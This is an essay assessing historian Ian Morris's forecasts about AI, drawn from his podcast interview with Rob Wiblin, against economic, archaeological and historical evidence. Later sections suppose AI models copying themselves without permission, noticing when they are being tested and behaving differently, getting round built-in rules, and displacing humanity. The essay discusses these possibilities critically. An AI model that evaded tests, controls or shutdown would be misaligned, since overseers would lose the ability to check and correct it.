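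Daron Acemoglu predicted a small effect on productivity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 per cent over the decade. He relied on studies of earlier and much weaker systems, so his estimate is probably too low by now.

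*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, gives a more lasting reason for caution. When machines make some tasks very cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on the tasks that remain slow and expensive, and those tasks limit how fast the whole economy grows. Yet in the same models, growth can accelerate without limit if machines also take over producing ideas.

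Morris compared the present to 1776, when nobody watching a demonstration of James Watt's steam engine could have foreseen what would follow. The comparison also suggests a long wait, since Nicholas Crafts, in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), found that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect after 1850. Three ordinary years don't refute Morris, though they do count against his phrase "about to". Elsewhere in the interview he expected the transformation to take a couple of generations, which fits the evidence better.

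### Physical limits

Wiblin also asked whether growth must soon run into the planet's limits. Morris replied that each limit applies to a particular way of getting energy. As he recalled it, the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons calculated that Britain would need hundreds of millions of horses to replace its steam engines, far more than it could feed. Coal had removed that limit but now has limits of its own. In his 2010 talk, Morris doubted that material shortages would be decisive, but he warned that fear of them can start wars, as it helped to do in Germany and Japan.

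A rough calculation supports him for this century. The projection of 5,000 points requires about 1.2 million kilocalories per person per day. For ten billion people, that is about 580 terawatts, nearly 30 times what the world uses now but only a third of 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But an economy 22,000 times larger than today's, which Wiblin also considered, would use more energy than all the sunlight reaching the planet if energy use grew in step. Wiblin's answer was that growth would have moved into space by then.

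### Could people choose to stand still?

A society might also avoid both the Singularity and Nightfall by choosing a stable future, if Graeber and Wengrow are right that people have always been free to decide how to live together. They see signs of this freedom in the rich graves at Sungir and the monuments of Peru's fishing societies, whereas Morris attributes the graves and monuments to food supplies that a few people could control.

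Some evidence supports Morris. By 6000 BCE some of the Peruvians were diving for food so often that cold water made bony spurs grow in their ears. He guesses that they later captured perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 kilocalories a day, about twice what most foragers managed. His e-book gives almost the same range, 8,000 to 9,500, for the most advanced farmers in China between 3000 and 2500 BCE. If he is right, it is less surprising that people who fished could build on the scale of people who farmed. But this is a guess, and he made it knowing about the pyramids. A surplus also explains only how people were able to build a pyramid, not why they built one instead of resting.

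His stronger argument is that societies which refuse a more productive way of life tend to lose out to neighbours that adopt it. Japan's rulers, for example, restricted foreign trade and contact from the 1630s and kept the country fairly stable for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open. This pressure comes from rivals, so a limit that every state accepted could hold, but in 2010 Morris pointed to how hard states were finding it to agree even on climate policy.

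## What does he expect machine intelligence to do to humanity?

In 2010 Morris thought people might become vastly cleverer over the coming century, but by 2023 he thought it more likely that something other than people would end up in charge.

In the last chapter of *Why the West Rules*, he imagined everyone in the most developed countries having total recall of all the world's information, their brains networked "like—or into—a giant computer". In Stanford News' *Humanity is turning into a 'different kind of animal,' Stanford historian says* (2015), he similarly said that the next hundred years might produce technologically enhanced "post-humans" as far removed from us as we are from Neanderthals.

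Eight years later he told 80,000 Hours that events did not seem to be going that way. He said a machine intelligence would not think of itself as artificial. It would be a different intelligence with its own wishes, and it might not want to share its being with us. He doubted that its main goal would be to make Ray Kurzweil, who hopes to upload his mind to a computer, live forever. Morris's view had changed gradually. By his own account, he already sensed while writing his 2014 book on war that machines' intentions would matter more than people's at some point in the next century.

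Wiblin reached the same conclusion through an engineering argument. Because machines improve quickly and brains hardly at all, he argued, a brain would soon hold back any hybrid it was part of, and hybrids could remain dominant only if the whole world banned pure machines. He compared a merger to a nineteenth-century inventor trying to build an aircraft out of birds, when a bird adds nothing to a plane and could at most be a passenger. Morris liked the comparison. He said that nobody can scale up a sparrow into a 747, and that chess programs first beat people by searching through enormous numbers of moves, which is not how people play.

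This is a good argument against wiring brains into computers. It is a weaker reason to expect a completely alien mind, because developers make chatbots out of human writing, whereas engineers did not make the 747 out of sparrows. Henry Farrell and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that such models are better understood as a new way of organising what people already know, as print was, than as autonomous agents. If they are right, part of the 2010 prediction has come true through text instead of electrodes. But their view is harder to defend now that companies use the models as agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

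### The argument from evolution

Wiblin thought that people's opinions about AI depend mostly on whether they see it as a new kind of being or a new consumer product. Morris sees a new kind of being, and he reasons about it as an evolutionist. Between them, the two men made roughly this argument:

1. Machines will copy themselves, with changes.
2. Selection will act on the copies, and those that are best at spreading will become the most common.
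3. More capable species have displaced their less capable relatives, as *Homo sapiens* displaced the Neanderthals.
4. The losers could neither foresee this nor prevent it, and people are now in their position.

In 2023 Wiblin conceded that AI models could not yet copy and modify themselves, but Morris said that they were already creating their successors as much as people were. That was an exaggeration then, but it is less of one now that AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, though people still decide which models to train and pay for the chips. A model is easy to copy because it is a file, but the copy is exact, and evolution needs variation. Morris saw this difficulty and wondered whether machines would want to keep everything the same forever. He suggested that immortality might be a disadvantage for them, since death makes room for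 new designs.

The selection of AI models so far looks like breeding. Developers change a model, keep the version that people find useful and run many copies of it. Breeders usually get what they want, but they can only select for what they can see. People who bred dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. In the same way, developers who select for good test results could end up with models that are good at noticing when they are being tested.

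Morris said it was foolish to think that people would be the only influence on how machines evolve. Competition already limits developers' choices, because a company will run fewer copies of models that don't sell, even if its engineers prefer them. Selection by people would give way to natural selection if machines could obtain computers and copy themselves without permission. The models best at copying themselves would then become the most common, even if they weren't useful.

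The fossil record is messier than Morris's summary of bigger-brained species replacing smaller-brained ones. Neanderthals had brains at least as big as ours. Morris himself said that fewer archaeologists now believe modern humans hunted their relatives to extinction, and that modern humans may have replaced them by being more genetically diverse and reproducing more successfully. The two groups also interbred, and most people outside Africa carry about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA, so his best example of one intelligence replacing another was partly a merger. Plenty of far less intelligent species, from beetles to bacteria, thrive alongside us. Displacement is likely when two species need the same things, so whether machines displace us depends largely on what they will need.

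The comparison with the Neanderthals is weakest on foresight. People design machines and own the factories that make them, while the Neanderthals had no such control over *Homo sapiens*. People also foresaw, at least in outline, that machines might succeed us. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler argued in a published letter, "Darwin among the Machines", that machines were evolving into our successors and that people should destroy them all. Morris replies to such examples that if enough people guess, some will be roughly right by accident, and nobody will know which. That is a reason to be modest about the details, but it does not show that nothing can be done.

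Even if all four premises were true, they would support the claim that AI will cause a large change, but not that it will do so within years.

### Would the machines be conscious?

Morris said of machines, "Of course they're going to develop some sort of consciousness." He argued that consciousness evolved because it was useful, without anyone intending it. An animal that knows where its body ends and the world begins can move and solve problems better than one that doesn't. He expects machines to acquire something similar, though it may be as far beyond our understanding as our minds are beyond a tree's.

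Trees have evolved for hundreds of millions of years without, in his view, becoming conscious, so evolution does not always produce consciousness. A program running in a data centre has no body whose edges it needs to know. He had also just praised the comparison with aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings. Machines might likewise do everything that consciousness helps animals to do without being conscious. None of this rules out conscious machines, but evolution does not justify his "of course". The rest of his argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious, since, as Wiblin pointed out, bacteria evolve perfectly well without consciousness.

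### What happened to the horses

Morris and his wife keep horses, and he used them to explain what living beside a superior intelligence might be like. Horses understand a few of the things people want from them and almost nothing else about the human world. After people domesticated them, around 3000 BCE, their numbers grew for thousands of years. After the internal combustion engine arrived, their numbers fell by what Morris put at "90-some percent".

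He took the comparison from a paper by Matthew Lowenstein, a historian of modern China at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Lowenstein counts more than 25 million horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States in 1920 and about 3 million by 1970, a fall of 88 per cent. Morris's figure of 90 per cent is right for America but not for the world. There are still about 60 million horses worldwide, so a 90 per cent fall would mean there had once been 600 million.

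According to Lowenstein's history, people worried early on that canals, railways and even bicycles would make horses redundant. Railways did take over long journeys, but during the early industrial revolution they increased trade so much that more horses were needed to carry goods to and from the stations. Horse numbers collapsed only when lorries and combine harvesters, helped by good rural roads, could do nearly all their remaining jobs. Decades in which each new machine created more work than it destroyed could likewise give workers false comfort.

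Conffab's *Horses* (2025), a repost of an essay by Andy Jones of the AI company Anthropic, makes the point more sharply, claiming that engines improved by about 20 per cent a decade for two centuries and then 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Alongside this, the essay charts technical questions answered at Anthropic. AI answered few of them in October 2024 but more than people did by early 2025. The essay makes the horses' decline too sudden, though, since American farms had about 19 million horses and mules in 1930 and nearly 8 million in 1950, a fall of about 60 per cent.

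Lowenstein thinks trade will not protect people, though economists might argue that it would. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But his theory implies only that labour will be worth something, not that it will be worth enough to live on. In 1950, somebody would still have paid for a horse to pull a cart, but not enough to cover its hay. People were fond of horses, yet they turned the land that had fed them over to other uses. Lowenstein concludes that the world should consider dramatically slowing or halting advanced AI.

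Morris took the same story more calmly, saying that perhaps machines will do things we can't comprehend while people keep their little bit of the world and seldom notice. American horses give this some support, because their numbers have roughly doubled since 1970. But nearly all of them are kept for sport or pleasure, so they survive because people like them.

*What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions* (2024) reverses the analogy by treating AI as the horse, a different intelligence that adds to human abilities through trust and mutual adjustment. This describes fairly well how many people use AI now. How long it stays true depends on who is in control, which is the question in dispute.

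### Why he expects little violence

Although Morris compares people to Neanderthals and horses, he does not expect machines to hunt us down. His main reason comes from his argument in *War! What Is It Good For?* that wars have gradually made violence less common. The winners absorbed the losers into larger societies, whose rulers suppressed fighting among their subjects so that they would work and pay taxes. As states grew stronger, people had less to gain from violence. Morris says that he doesn't settle arguments with his students by hitting them with a rock because he would lose far more than he gained. People would be similarly unwise to fight a superintelligence, and it would have little reason to fight them. It might even stop them from fighting each other.

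In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *What War Is Good For* (2014), Morris says that 10 to 20 per cent of people in the last surviving Stone Age societies died violently, and that archaeologists suggest similar rates for prehistory. He puts the rate in twentieth-century industrialised societies at 1 to 2 per cent, despite two world wars and several genocides. On the podcast he rounded this to a fall from 10 per cent to 1. He says much of the fall came before modern times, and told Stanford News that the rate had dropped by at least two thirds between the invention of farming and the ancient empires.

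The modern figure is fairly secure, but the prehistoric one is not. Much of the dispute goes back to Lawrence Keeley's *War Before Civilization* (1996), which used nine archaeological cases to suggest that war caused between 7 and 40 per cent of prehistoric deaths. The psychologist Steven Pinker later extended the list, and in *Pinker's List* (2013) the anthropologist Brian Ferguson objects that such lists select unusually bloody sites and treat them as typical. In *the war over war*, the evolutionary scientist Peter Turchin thinks that war was probably rare in the ice age, when a threatened band could usually move away, but he adds that any fighting that did occur would have left no clear trace.

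Skeletons can also understate past violence, because many fatal wounds never touch bone. *Large-scale violence in Late Neolithic Western Europe based on expanded skeletal evidence* estimates that only about 30 per cent of arrow wounds hit bone. At the burial site it describes, San Juan ante Portam Latinam in northern Spain, 10.1 per cent of 338 people had injuries that had not healed before they died. That is close to Morris's figure, but the site was exceptionally violent even for its time, and its people lived thousands of years after farming began.

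Violence may have risen before it fell. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* concludes that the scale and prevalence of violence changed dramatically during the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers. On the coast of Chile's Atacama Desert, people fished and foraged for 10,000 years without a central government, and *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* finds violence throughout that period. The paper attributes the high rates to the lack of central power, as Morris would. But lethal violence also rose sharply partway through the period, and the lack of a central government can't explain that rise because it was the same before and after.

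Morris's argument also faces a statistical objection. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* cites several critics of how Pinker groups deaths from very different places and spans of time. Two of them, Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt, found that larger populations lose a smaller share of their people in war, whether or not they have states. A band of 50 can lose a fifth of its members in a single morning, which hardly any country could. So size may explain some of what Morris credits to government, which lends some support to the Times Higher Education reviewer who called his book "overly monocausal and systematic".

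Even so, the decline in recent centuries is real, and strong governments plausibly caused much of it. Why rulers protected their subjects matters more here than whether the starting figure was 10 per cent or 3.

### Would machines have a reason to protect us?

Wiblin replied that states protect people partly because people are productive. In some oil states, where most wealth comes out of the ground, a small elite needs only an army that can hold the oil fields. He expected an economy run by machines to be more like that. In chess, a person and a computer together could for a time beat either alone, but computers kept improving until the person only added mistakes. Once the same is true of running companies, he asked, why would machines go on trading peacefully with beings who want a lot of resources and contribute nothing? He added that the United States became peaceful after settlers had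 driven the previous inhabitants off nearly all the land.

Morris asked what humans and machines would fight over. Machines don't eat, and they may not want land. They will need energy, but he thought a superintelligence could collect so much from the sun that human consumption would be trivial. He also pointed out that people fight more over reputation and sex than over resources, and nobody knows whether machines will care about reputation.

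Collecting sunlight takes space, however. The 580 terawatts that ten billion people would need at 5,000 points on Morris's index would take about 14 million square kilometres of solar panels, assuming the panels average 40 watts per square metre over day and night. That is nearly a tenth of the Earth's land. Machines could put their panels in deserts or space, but people could still lose land, just as horses lost their pastures without anybody wanting to harm them.

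Morris's theory of war also supports Wiblin's position more than his own. In his account, peace comes after conquest, and conquerors spared the losers because they could tax them. A machine that had nothing to gain from human work would lack that reason to spare people.

Morris also said that competition between species tends to be brutal and to end in extinction, and that anyone who simply extrapolates from the past would expect humanity as we know it to disappear "really quite soon". This is hard to reconcile with his optimism about violence, which also extrapolates from the past. Both can be right only if extinction can be peaceful. It can be, since a species dies out if it has too few young, and Morris suggested that something like this may have happened to the Neanderthals. But that makes his forecast of little violence much less reassuring, because humanity could still die out.

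People might also give up control willingly. In the 2022 episode by Wiblin and Harris, Morris wondered what would happen to democracy if algorithms made better decisions than politicians, and whether it would then be better to ask Google to take over our lives. Wiblin favours eventually handing over direct control, provided people first take a few extra years to think about what sort of beings they want to share the world with.

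### Can anyone stop it?

Morris doubted that people would get to choose. He said that it was already impossible to switch AI off by pulling the plug, and that it would become "an unstoppable force", like a species replacing a less intelligent competitor. A review in the New Statesman (2023) also argued that there was "no chance of any pause", because companies and armed forces were racing one another. That is a better reason than Morris's, because competition really does drive developers. It also leaves more hope, since competitors, unlike genes, can agree to slow down.

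For now, people can shut AI models down. The models run in data centres that people own and supply with power, and the most advanced chips come from very few factories, which gives governments a choke point.

Developers could stop too, but none has much reason to stop alone. As the New Statesman noted, Elon Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter in March 2023 demanding that AI laboratories pause their work. The laboratories carried on. A company that paused by itself might gain time to make its own models safer, but its rivals would keep going, so the pause would hardly slow the field.

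Steering AI is different from stopping it. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that AI is already widely used but that its meaning will depend on the uses people design: "We are still driving the story." Morris was sceptical of one kind of steering, a built-in rule never to harm a human, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. He found it hard to imagine a superintelligence that could not get round such a rule.

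A machine that can break a rule may still not want to, and Wiblin hoped to give machines preferences like ours and an aversion to violence. Developers already attempt something similar. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave.

It is hard to tell whether this works, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. More capable models are harder to check, so Morris's doubt about rules applies to preferences too.

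### Who would the stories be about?

Morris did not present any of this as expert knowledge. He said that the more he learned about AI, the less equipped he felt to write about it in detail, and he had backed away partly because so many others were already doing interesting work. He described other historians' reactions to his forecasting as mixed. Even the most positive told him that it was nice to interest a wider audience but that this kind of work was not really serious. The episode seems to have drawn little published comment, and Morris does not seem to have returned to AI at any length since.

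He best remembered the response of the novelist Margaret Atwood, who commented on his Princeton lectures in 2012. He recalled her saying that stories are about human beings, and that if his new world arrives, the human interest dies, along with everything that makes life worth living. Her published comment has a different emphasis. Its title is "When the Lights Go Out: Human Values after the Collapse of Civilization", so she was thinking about collapse at least as much as transformation.

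Wiblin asked Morris whether he would be happy for a language model to write his next book better and faster than he could. Morris said he would be sad to lose the work and the royalties but would love to see everything he had been attempting "done right". He doubted this would last, because he expected machines to lose interest in writing for people.
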